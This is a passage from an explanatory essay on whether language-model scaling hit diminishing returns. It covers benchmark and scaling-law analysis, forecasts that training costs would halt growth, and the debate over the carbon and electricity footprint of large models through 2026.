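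### Whether the slope was falling

"Diminishing returns" can mean that each extra billion parameters brings less than the billion before. Hardly anyone disputed that. A more serious problem would be if each doubling in size removed a smaller share of the remaining errors than the previous doubling. The published zero-shot scores allow a rough check:

| Model | Parameters | LAMBADA score | Errors removed per doubling since the previous model |
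|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 63.2% | – |
| Megatron-LM | 8.3 billion | 66.5% | about 4% |
| Turing-NLG | 17 billion | 68.0% | about 4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 76.2% | about 8% |

The gains that Bisk and colleagues complained about in April were small, but they weren't shrinking. The step from Megatron-LM to Turing-NLG looked poor mainly because it only doubled the parameter count. Going from GPT-2 to Turing-NLG cut errors by 13% with about 11 times the parameters, and going from Turing-NLG to GPT-3 cut them by 26% with about 10 times, so on these figures the gains from scaling had just increased.

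However, the table compares the models only by size, and they differ in other ways too. A 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, smaller than Turing-NLG, scored 72.5%. So more than half of GPT-3's 8-point lead must have come from something other than size, most likely the training text. GPT-3's training text included two large collections of books, which probably helped with passages from novels.

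A fairer test compares models of different sizes trained on the same text. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) described one such family from DeepMind, the largest of which was the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. The GPT-3 series is another, and every model in both families was trained on 300 billion tokens.

| Family | Parameters | LAMBADA score | Errors removed per doubling |
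|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 63.6% | – |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | 72.5% | about 8% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 76.2% | about 4% |
| Gopher | 1.4 billion | 62.1% | – |
| Gopher | 7.1 billion | 68.5% | about 8% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 74.5% | about 4% |

The returns do shrink here, by about half in both families. This drop supports the final version of the Bisk paper much better than the scores the paper used do.

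But the largest models in these families were trained on no more text than the small ones, which may be why they fell short. In 2022 DeepMind researchers led by Jordan Hoffmann tested this with Chinchilla, which took about as much computation to train as Gopher but had a quarter as many parameters (70 billion) and learned from more than four times as many tokens (1.4 trillion). Chinchilla scored 77.4% on LAMBADA, so part of the slowdown in improvement had come from making models larger without training them on more text.

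LAMBADA may also have had little room left for improvement. In 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia built a model with 530 billion parameters that scored 76.6% zero-shot, almost the same as GPT-3. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, reached 77.9% in 2022. PaLM scored 89.7% with examples in the prompt, so a good part of the remaining zero-shot error came from the task being unclear without them.

The same models' scores followed very different patterns on other tests. On a set of reading questions from high-school exams, where guessing gives 25%, the Gopher-family models with 417 million, 1.4 billion and 7.1 billion parameters scored 27%, 26% and 31%. Gopher itself scored 72%, far above what a line through those three results would have predicted. On abstract algebra questions, however, Gopher scored 25% and the 7.1-billion-parameter model 28%.

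Rae and colleagues found that Gopher improved on the best smaller model by more than 25% in relative terms on about half of 152 tasks, and made no improvement on 16. The gains were largest in knowledge of academic subjects and smallest in mathematics and logical reasoning. Rae and colleagues thought scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. This objection to scaling was more careful than any LAMBADA could support. It is consistent with the later success of reasoning models, which had extra training for such problems.

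### The scaling laws

OpenAI's own researchers had predicted diminishing returns three months before Bisk and colleagues complained of them. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a large number of transformers, with up to 1.5 billion parameters and 23 billion tokens of text, and measured their loss on text kept out of training. When only one resource was scarce, the loss followed simple formulas:

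L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary and word positions. D is the number of training tokens. C is the amount of computation, assuming developers split it optimally between a larger model and longer training. It is measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computation at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

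Each formula is a power law, which means that multiplying the resource by some factor always multiplies the loss by the same fraction. Doubling the parameters multiplies it by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95:

| Resource | Loss after doubling it | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 95% of what it was | about 9,000 times |
| Training text | 94% | about 1,500 times |
| Computation | 97% | about a million times |

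Returns on such a curve diminish by definition. With plenty of text, the first formula gives a loss of 2.30 for 1.5 billion parameters, 1.93 for 15 billion and 1.62 for 150 billion. The second step adds ten times as many parameters as the first and reduces the loss by slightly less. Kaplan and colleagues said that there were diminishing returns, and in the same discussion they wrote that their results strongly suggested larger models would continue to perform better.

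So both camps could accept the same curve and disagree about whether the next step was worthwhile. The formula couldn't resolve that disagreement, because the loss is an average over all the words in a text, and a small change in the average can hide a large change in one ability. Kaplan and colleagues compared this to economic growth, where the smooth total doesn't show which technologies produced it. From 13 to 175 billion parameters, the formula predicts a loss about 18% lower. Over that range, the GPT-3 series went from failing most three-digit sums to getting most of them right, but barely improved on ANLI.

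A small percentage fall in loss may also be a large share of the improvement that is possible. Nobody can predict every word of a text, so even a perfect model would have some loss. If that minimum were 1.5, a fall from 2.0 to 1.9 would be only 5% of the total loss but 20% of the loss that a better model could remove.

### Where the curve had to end

For the same reason, Kaplan and colleagues expected their trends to level off eventually, and they estimated where, although they saw no sign of it yet. Their formulas recommended using extra computation mostly to make models larger, so that ten times the computation meant about five times the parameters and only twice the text. If text grew that slowly, the loss predicted from computation would eventually drop below the lowest loss that the amount of text allowed, so the two formulas could not both hold beyond that point.

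"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) estimated that its trends for compute and data would contradict each other at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though these figures could be off by about a factor of ten either way. The paper speculated that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in written language.

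GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, so it was already quite close. Brown and colleagues found at most a slight departure from the trend. Rae and colleagues reported that Gopher's loss was noticeably worse than a straight extension of its smaller relatives' results, which is what a shortage of text would produce. By another rule in the Kaplan paper, a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 100 billion tokens to avoid being hurt by such a shortage, and one with 280 billion needs 1.5 trillion. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and its 7-billion-parameter relative were both trained on 300 billion tokens.

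Kaplan and colleagues' forecast of a breaking point failed because it assumed that developers would follow their recommendation to increase model size faster than training text. Hoffmann's team found instead that the two should grow at about the same rate, and developers changed course. In 2024 Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model with about 44 times the computation at which Kaplan and colleagues had expected trouble.

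Kaplan and colleagues had warned that it was difficult to know when to trust the formulas without a theory behind them. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) says that why the loss follows a power law is still unresolved.

### "A disappointing paper"

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) made a more detailed case against GPT-3 within days of its announcement, in a post called *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. Nostalgebraist was an enthusiastic user of GPT-2 and thought that transformers already understood a lot of language. According to the post, GPT-2 had shown that making transformers bigger produced surprising results, and GPT-3 repeated the point with bigger numbers.

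In the discussion below the post, nostalgebraist looked at the graphs for individual tasks. LAMBADA and similar tests were encouraging, but on many others, few-shot scores had either flattened out well below those of fine-tuned models or varied too much to show a trend. Most abilities did not improve with size as smoothly as the loss did. These graphs were better evidence of diminishing returns than three LAMBADA scores, because they covered dozens of tasks within one family of models.

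A commenter, dxu, replied that some scores, such as those for arithmetic, had stayed flat over several model sizes and then jumped, so a flat stretch didn't prove that the next model would fail. nostalgebraist thought many of the supposed jumps were noise. The graphs had too few points for either to prove their case. Another commenter reported that somebody had closed half the gap on one of the flat tasks just by rewording the prompt. A year later, Gopher's reading scores clearly showed the pattern dxu had described.

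Later, nostalgebraist stood by most of the criticism but withdrew the claim that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable. Another mistake was assuming that no one would use few-shot prompting as a practical tool, because a few days spent preparing data for fine-tuning would give better results. OpenAI then began offering GPT-3 as a product that people used through prompts, which took nostalgebraist completely by surprise. The reading of the benchmark graphs was mostly fair, but a general tool that is worse than a specialised one at each task can still be very useful to someone who has a hundred small tasks and no labelled data for any of them.

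### The "wall" of late 2024

The argument came back in November 2024, when The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that year to start his own company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At a conference in December he said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computers kept getting faster but there was only one internet to train on. Marcus said his warnings had been confirmed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that "there is no wall".

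OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and called it its largest model yet. On a hard mathematics competition, OpenAI reported scores of 9.3% for GPT-4o, 36.7% for GPT-4.5 and 87.3% for o3-mini, a small model trained to reason. Larger pretraining probably accounted for much of GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4o, though OpenAI didn't disclose enough to confirm this. But reasoning training achieved far more, in a model that was much cheaper to run. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for programmers within five months.

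People who spoke of a wall could mean that the scaling laws had stopped working or that following them was no longer worthwhile. The public evidence supports only the second claim, and only partly. A model could be disappointing even if the scaling laws still held, because under them ten times the computation reduces the loss by about 11%. Once reasoning training worked, developers also had a better use for some of their computers.

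Progress as a whole did not stall. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, choosing the values that best fit all the scores together. This makes it possible to compare GPT-4 with models that take much harder tests, which no single benchmark can do for long. The units are arbitrary, so the changes matter more than the totals:

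| Model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Epoch estimated in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. Its latest figure, from the page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), implies a rise of about 16 points a year since GPT-5. People who concluded from the reports of late 2024 that language models were about to stop improving were wrong.

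But the index can't show that returns stopped diminishing. It measures improvement per year, and developers multiplied their computing power over those years, as a power law requires for steady progress. It also scores finished systems, including their post-training and reasoning, and the faster growth began in the same year as the first reasoning models. Gains from pretraining alone could therefore have slowed even as the total rose faster.

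## Forecasts that cost would stop the growth of models

In 2019 and 2020 some researchers predicted that the cost of training would soon stop language models from growing. Others accepted that the largest companies could pay, but doubted that the results were worth the money, the electricity and the damage to the climate. Growing budgets can disprove the prediction, but they don't show that the money was well spent.

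### Pesenti's wall

Jérôme Pesenti, then Facebook's vice president of AI, told Wired in December 2019 that the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold each year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP*. An experiment might already cost seven figures, he said, but nine or ten figures was not possible because "nobody can afford that". He expected the field to "hit the wall" at some point and thought that in many ways it already had.

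Pesenti accepted that scaling worked but worried about its cost. In another part of the interview, which Fudzilla (2019) quotes, he said that deep learning tends to behave better and handle broader tasks as developers scale it up.

If a top experiment cost $5 million in 2019 and the cost grew tenfold each year, it would reach $50 million in 2020, nine figures in 2021 ($500 million) and ten figures in 2022 ($5 billion). By 2026 it would be $50 trillion, which is more than the United States produces in a year. Since the growth rate had to fall, Pesenti could usefully predict only when it would fall and how much companies would be spending by then.

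At a conference in July 2019, Pesenti cited an OpenAI analysis showing that the computation used by the leading systems had grown tenfold a year since 2012 (VentureBeat, 2019). He expected companies to keep using more, but said "it will go slower". Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. OpenAI's tenfold figure was for computation, not money, so Pesenti probably overstated how fast costs were rising even in 2019. At 2.4 times a year, a $5 million experiment becomes a $100 million one in about three and a half years and a $1 billion one in about six.

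He was wrong about the ceiling. OpenAI didn't publish the cost of GPT-3, but other figures allow a rough estimate. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, calculated that the training would have taken 10,000 Nvidia chips about 14.8 days, or 3.55 million chip-hours. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, listed cloud prices of $0.74 to $2.48 an hour for the same type of chip, which gives a total of $2.6 million to $8.8 million. The later figures below come from a remark by Sam Altman, Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, the Chinese company DeepSeek's own report, and Epoch AI:

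| Model | Year | Training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $2.6–8.8 million | Chip-hours at 2019 cloud prices |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | over $100 million | Altman |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 2024 | about $170 million | AI Index estimate |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | $5.6 million | DeepSeek, final run only |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about $490 million | Epoch AI estimate |

These amounts don't all cover the same things, and most leave out salaries and failed attempts, but they show that nine-figure spending was possible within about three years. Pesenti's own company, Facebook, spent that much to train Llama 3.1 after it was renamed Meta.

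Training costs of $1 billion or more are harder to document for a single model, because developers rarely publish them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in mid-2024 that some models then in training cost closer to $1 billion. If experiments are included, spending passed that level some time ago. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than the final training of models it released.

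Pesenti's ceiling was doubtful even when he proposed it. Facebook's revenue in 2019 was about $71 billion, so it could have paid for a $100 million experiment with 0.14% of a year's revenue, or a $1 billion experiment with 1.4%. Pesenti probably meant that no experiment was worth so much. That was reasonable when the best language model available was GPT-2 or T5, but much less so once companies could sell access to the models.

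Pesenti's practical advice, that researchers should think about costs and benefits and get the most out of the computers they had, has held up better. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, fewer than GPT-3's, though on much faster chips, and produced a far better model. Weights & Biases' *Jerome Pesenti — Large Language Models, PyTorch, and Meta*, an interview from after he left Meta, presents him as excited by the progress of language models but sceptical of the term "AGI".

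### Fitting computation to error rates

Pesenti gave no calculation to support his prediction of a wall. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues attempted one in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (July 2020). They used data from 1,058 research papers to estimate how much more computation each improvement in accuracy had needed, and what further improvements would cost if the pattern continued.

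"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" begins with a theoretical explanation of why deep learning needs so much computation. In one simulation, 1,000 factors might affect a result but only 10 do. A model given only those 10 reaches a certain accuracy after 15 observations, while a model given all 1,000 needs 1,500 observations to do as well. Penalising the larger model for using unnecessary factors reduces this to 175, but the amount of computation falls much less. The larger model is still useful because an expert who chooses the factors by hand may miss one, and no amount of data will fix that mistake.

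Neural networks are flexible in this way, and they often have more parameters than training examples. If developers keep it so, doubling the examples also means doubling the parameters. Training cost depends on one multiplied by the other, so it goes up four times. Statistical theory also implies that the typical error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many. Together these give a minimum cost for each improvement:

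computation ∝ (1 ÷ error)⁴

Halving the error therefore takes at least 2⁴, or 16, times the computation. Thompson and colleagues estimated the actual exponent from published results. On ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, it was about 9, with a plausible range from 7 to 13.9, so halving the errors had taken about 2⁹, or 512, times the computation. OpenAI's scaling laws have the same mathematical form.

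Few papers on the other tests reported how much computation their models needed. For these, the researchers multiplied the number of processors by their speed and the training time, which is a less precise measure. It gave these results:

| Test | Exponent | Extra computation needed to halve the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage (SQuAD 1.1) | 7.7 | about 200 times |
| Recognising objects (ImageNet) | about 14 | about 16,000 times |
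| Locating objects, finding names in text, translating into French | around 50 | about 10¹⁵ times |

The researchers then extended the fitted curves to lower error rates and converted the computation into dollars at the prices of the time. They used both the power law and an exponential curve, because the two fitted the existing results about equally well:

| Test | Best error then | Target | Cost on the power law | Cost on the exponential curve |
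|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.5% | 5% | $100 billion | $10¹⁹ |
| ImageNet | 11.5% | 1% | $10²⁰ | $10¹¹² |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 4.6% | 2% | $10 million | $10¹⁵ |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 4.6% | 1% | $10 billion | $10³² |
| English to French | 54.4% | 30% | $10¹⁵ | $10²² |
| English to French | 54.4% | 10% | $10³⁵ | $10¹⁰⁰ |

Most of these numbers mean little in themselves. For 1% error on ImageNet, the two projections differ by 92 orders of magnitude, an even wider gap than in the 2019 grammar study. Thompson and colleagues didn't expect anyone to spend such sums. They used the projections to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become, and concluded that progress "along current lines" was rapidly becoming unsustainable.

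The projection assumes progress "along current lines", and lower prices and better methods can change it a great deal. For example, it put the cost of reaching a 5% error rate on ImageNet at $100 billion. The researchers' own data suggested that three years of better algorithms was worth about ten times as much computation, although they warned that this might not hold for the very best systems. Six years at that rate would reduce the cost to $1 billion. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubles roughly every two years, which would reduce the cost further to about $125 million, or about a quarter of the estimated cost of Grok 4. So a target that looked unaffordable in 2020 may be affordable in 2026, even though nobody has a budget of $100 billion for one model.

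Nobody seems to have spent the $125 million on ImageNet either. The best published error rate was still about 9% in 2022, and by then researchers had mostly moved on to other tests. A 2021 study estimated that about 6% of the labels in the part of ImageNet used for testing were wrong, so a system with a 1% error rate would have to reproduce many of those mistakes. The translation target has a similar problem. Its "error" appears to be 100 minus a score for overlap with a human translation, and a second human translator would score far below 90 because they would choose different words.

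SQuAD is the closest of these tests to what language models do, and its power-law projection was the least alarming, at $10 million for a 2% error rate. Companies were soon spending ten times that on a single model. The paper was therefore much better evidence about the cost of removing the last errors on old tests than about a limit on language models.

Neil Thompson's 2020 paper was right that progress depended heavily on computation. A 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho, Thompson and others found that the computation needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months. That is a more than 20-fold reduction in three years, faster than Thompson's 2020 estimate for images. But the study also found that recent progress owed more to increased computation than to better algorithms. Developers found more efficient methods, as the 2020 paper had said they must, but they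 also spent more.

### Five cars

The best-known estimate of language models' environmental impact comes from a paper Strubell and colleagues published in June 2019. They ran several models for up to a day each and measured the power used. They then multiplied that power by the training times developers had reported, added 58% for cooling and other overheads at a typical data centre, and converted the electricity to carbon dioxide using the American average of 0.954 pounds per kilowatt-hour.

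| Activity | Emissions in pounds of CO₂ equivalent |
|---|---|
| Training a large translation transformer | 192 |
| Training the smaller BERT | 1,438 |
| One passenger's flight between New York and San Francisco | 1,984 |
| A car over its lifetime, including fuel | 126,000 |
| Neural architecture search | 626,155 |

The last figure, about five times the one for the car, is for neural architecture search, an automatic process that tries out thousands of network designs to find a good one. Google had used this search to produce a translation model called the Evolved Transformer. The five-car comparison therefore didn't apply to training BERT, GPT-2 or any other single model. VentureBeat nevertheless wrote that training systems like GPT-2 could emit more carbon than five cars do in their lifetimes. Strubell's team had given only a cost for GPT-2, about $13,000 to $43,000, and had published no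 emissions figure because Google had not said how much power its chips used.

Patterson and colleagues showed in 2021 that the figure was also far too high for the search itself. Most of them worked at Google, and they included the researchers who had run the search. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that every step of the search trained a full-sized model. The search actually used a smaller model, which cut the computation per step by a factor of 2.3, and batches of data an eighth of the size. Correcting this reduced the estimate from 284 tonnes to 15.2 tonnes, about a quarter of a car's lifetime emissions. Google's chips and data centre were also more efficient than the average ones in the original calculation, which reduced the estimate further to 3.2 tonnes, or about one-eighteenth of a car's lifetime emissions.

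Google obviously had an interest in a lower figure, but it also had the actual measurements. Patterson and colleagues admitted that the necessary details were scattered around the original Google paper and hard to piece together, and Emma Strubell helped to improve their correction. They pointed out too that developers can reuse a design once a search has found it. Using the Evolved Transformer in a chatbot called Meena saved about 48 tonnes in training, some 15 times what the search had emitted. (The mistake had travelled quite far by then. When Thompson and colleagues wrote that the Evolved Transformer took more than two million GPU hours, they were giving a figure that matches Strubell's calculation. The search really took about 33,000 hours on Google's own chips.)

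But in the same correction, Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 552 tonnes, nearly as much as ten cars. So only a year after the mistaken figure was published, a real language model had emitted almost twice as much. The figure for GPT-3 is also an estimate, because they didn't know how Microsoft's data centre got its electricity and used the American average.

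They also found that size alone is a poor guide to emissions. Training a Google translation model with 619 billion parameters, more than three times as many as GPT-3, took only 24 megawatt-hours and emitted about 4 tonnes. This was because the model uses a small part of its network for each token and was trained in a data centre with cleaner electricity. The choice of model, chips and location could together change emissions by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

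Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues argued in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) that total emissions from training would fall if the whole field adopted the best of these practices. Emissions from the largest training runs have since risen. Meta estimated that training its largest Llama 3.1 model emitted 8,930 tonnes, before counting its purchases of clean energy, which is about 16 times the estimate for GPT-3.

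Another finding of the 2019 study has held up better but got much less attention. Strubell and colleagues examined the records of one of their own projects, a system for analysing the grammar of sentences. Training it once emitted 39 pounds of carbon dioxide, but developing it took 4,789 training jobs over about six months. Those jobs used 27 years of chip time and emitted 78,468 pounds, about 2,000 times as much. Counting only the final run can therefore miss most of the computing needed to develop a model. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's research spending suggests this is still true of the leading developers.

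### "Red AI"

The researchers who did this work on energy wanted others to ask whether a small gain was worth the cost. The search that produced the Evolved Transformer, for example, had raised the best English-to-German translation score by 0.1 points, and Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search cost about $150,000 in computing, even on Google's cheaper chips. None of these researchers claimed that training was about to become impossible.

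Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, turned this into a general criticism of how the field rewarded research. They worked at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and used the term "Red AI" for research that buys better scores with enormous amounts of computation. They described the cost of a result as:

cost ∝ E × D × H

The total cost is proportional to E × D × H, where E is the cost of processing one training example, D is the number of examples, and H is the number of experiments needed to find good settings. If all three rise tenfold, the total cost rises a thousandfold. Published papers often gave little information about H.

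"Green AI" (2019) sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences. At each conference, between 75% and 90% of the papers claimed an improvement in accuracy as their main contribution, while at two of them only 10% and 20% claimed one in efficiency. "Green AI" asked researchers to report the number of arithmetic operations behind each result. That number doesn't depend on the type of chip or the source of electricity, so researchers in different places can compare their methods fairly. However, it leaves out how much memory a model needs, which often determines who can run it at all.

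Schwartz and colleagues called Red AI valuable and conceded that the extra spending still produced better results, though at a falling rate. They wanted Red AI to be less dominant, so that "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" could still publish good work. GPT-3's later success doesn't contradict this and, if anything, made the problem of access worse.

The cost also affected the quality of the science, even at OpenAI, which had decided against retraining GPT-3 without the leftover test questions. A university group could not have afforded to repeat the training to check the results. Strubell and colleagues had proposed a public computing centre for academic researchers, and calculated that buying the hardware for their own grammar project would have cost $145,000, about half the price of renting it on demand.

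The concern about access was well founded. The AI Index reported that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024. The US National Science Foundation began a trial of a shared computing service for researchers that year, but it gives them far fewer resources than a leading developer has. Free downloads of trained models have probably helped more. A student can now run and adapt a model far better than GPT-3 on an ordinary computer, but she can't train one from scratch and usually can't find out exactly what text it was trained on.

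The campaign for reporting costs has had mixed results. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes the cost per puzzle beside each score, as "Green AI" recommended, but the leading developers have mostly become more secretive about training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

### Who pays for a larger model

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues asked "How big is too big?" and added a question about fairness. Bender had devised the octopus story with Alexander Koller, and Gebru was a leader of Google's research group on AI ethics. They wrote the paper in 2020, and Google asked the Google employees among them to withdraw it or take their names off it. Gebru left that December in a dispute over this request. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper appeared in March 2021.

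"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that the people who benefit from large models are mostly not the people who suffer from climate change. It cited the Maldives, which rising seas may cover by the end of the century, and Sudan, where floods had affected hundreds of thousands of people. Developers were building ever larger models for English and hardly any for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. The paper also argued that text from the internet over-represents people who are already well off, so collecting more of it doesn't make it more representative. It recommended "weighing the environmental and financial costs first", documenting training data carefully, and doing more research that did not depend on larger models.

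The paper repeated the mistaken estimate of 284 tonnes for the architecture search. Correcting it weakens that example but makes little difference to the argument, which is about who benefits and who is harmed. The same argument would apply to GPT-3's 552 tonnes.

In a brief reply, Patterson and colleagues agreed that the paper raised legitimate issues, but wrote that large models could benefit people everywhere. Their example was the efficient translation model, which improved translation most for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba. They calculated that if two billion people used it, training it would emit less per person than sending a text message.

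This is a good answer to the claim that large models do nothing for speakers of smaller languages. It is less good as a defence of large models in general, because they chose a model whose training emitted less than a hundredth as much as GPT-3's. The comparison also leaves out the electricity for running the model. Their own formula for a model's footprint has a term for this:

footprint = (energy for training + number of queries × energy per query) × emissions per unit of energy

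Nvidia estimated that 80–90% of the computing work in machine learning came from running models rather than training them. For a model with two billion users, answering queries could take far more computing than training.

Some of the harm has been more local than rising seas. To power its first large data centre in Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines near mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had poor air. In June 2025 the civil rights organisation NAACP gave notice that it intended to sue. The people who breathe the turbines' exhaust are easy to identify, which is rarely true of the people harmed by carbon dioxide emissions.

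### Spending, electricity and prices in 2025 and 2026

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to figures Tom's Hardware reported after the first quarter. Much of this is for running models, and some has nothing to do with AI. But 1% of the 2026 total would pay for seven of the billion-dollar experiments that Pesenti thought nobody could afford.

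Investors could still lose a great deal of money on this spending, even if the models work very well. OpenAI certainly has customers, as its finance chief said that its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, but that revenue doesn't guarantee a profit.

Electricity use has also grown quickly. In 2021 Patterson and colleagues wrote that the "long-feared explosion" had not happened, because data centres worldwide used only 6% more energy than in 2010 while doing several times as much computing. The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), estimated that their consumption had since grown by about 12% a year, reaching 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or about 1.5% of the world's electricity. The agency expected consumption to more than double by 2030. The total covers every kind of data centre, so AI accounts for only part of it.

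In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts. At full power, it would take less than an hour and a half to use as much electricity as training GPT-3 did.

Meanwhile, the price of a given ability has fallen sharply. The AI Index found that a model as good as GPT-3.5 on a broad test of knowledge cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, about 280 times less. The early version of o3 had cost an estimated $4,500 per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. In early 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.52 per puzzle.

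Staying at the frontier has become more expensive, while matching last year's frontier has become cheaper. Pesenti and Thompson's group were right that buying more of the same hardware for the same methods would become too expensive. But lower prices didn't make companies spend less. Patterson and colleagues had noted in 2021 that if training became cheaper, more people might do it and total energy use might rise.
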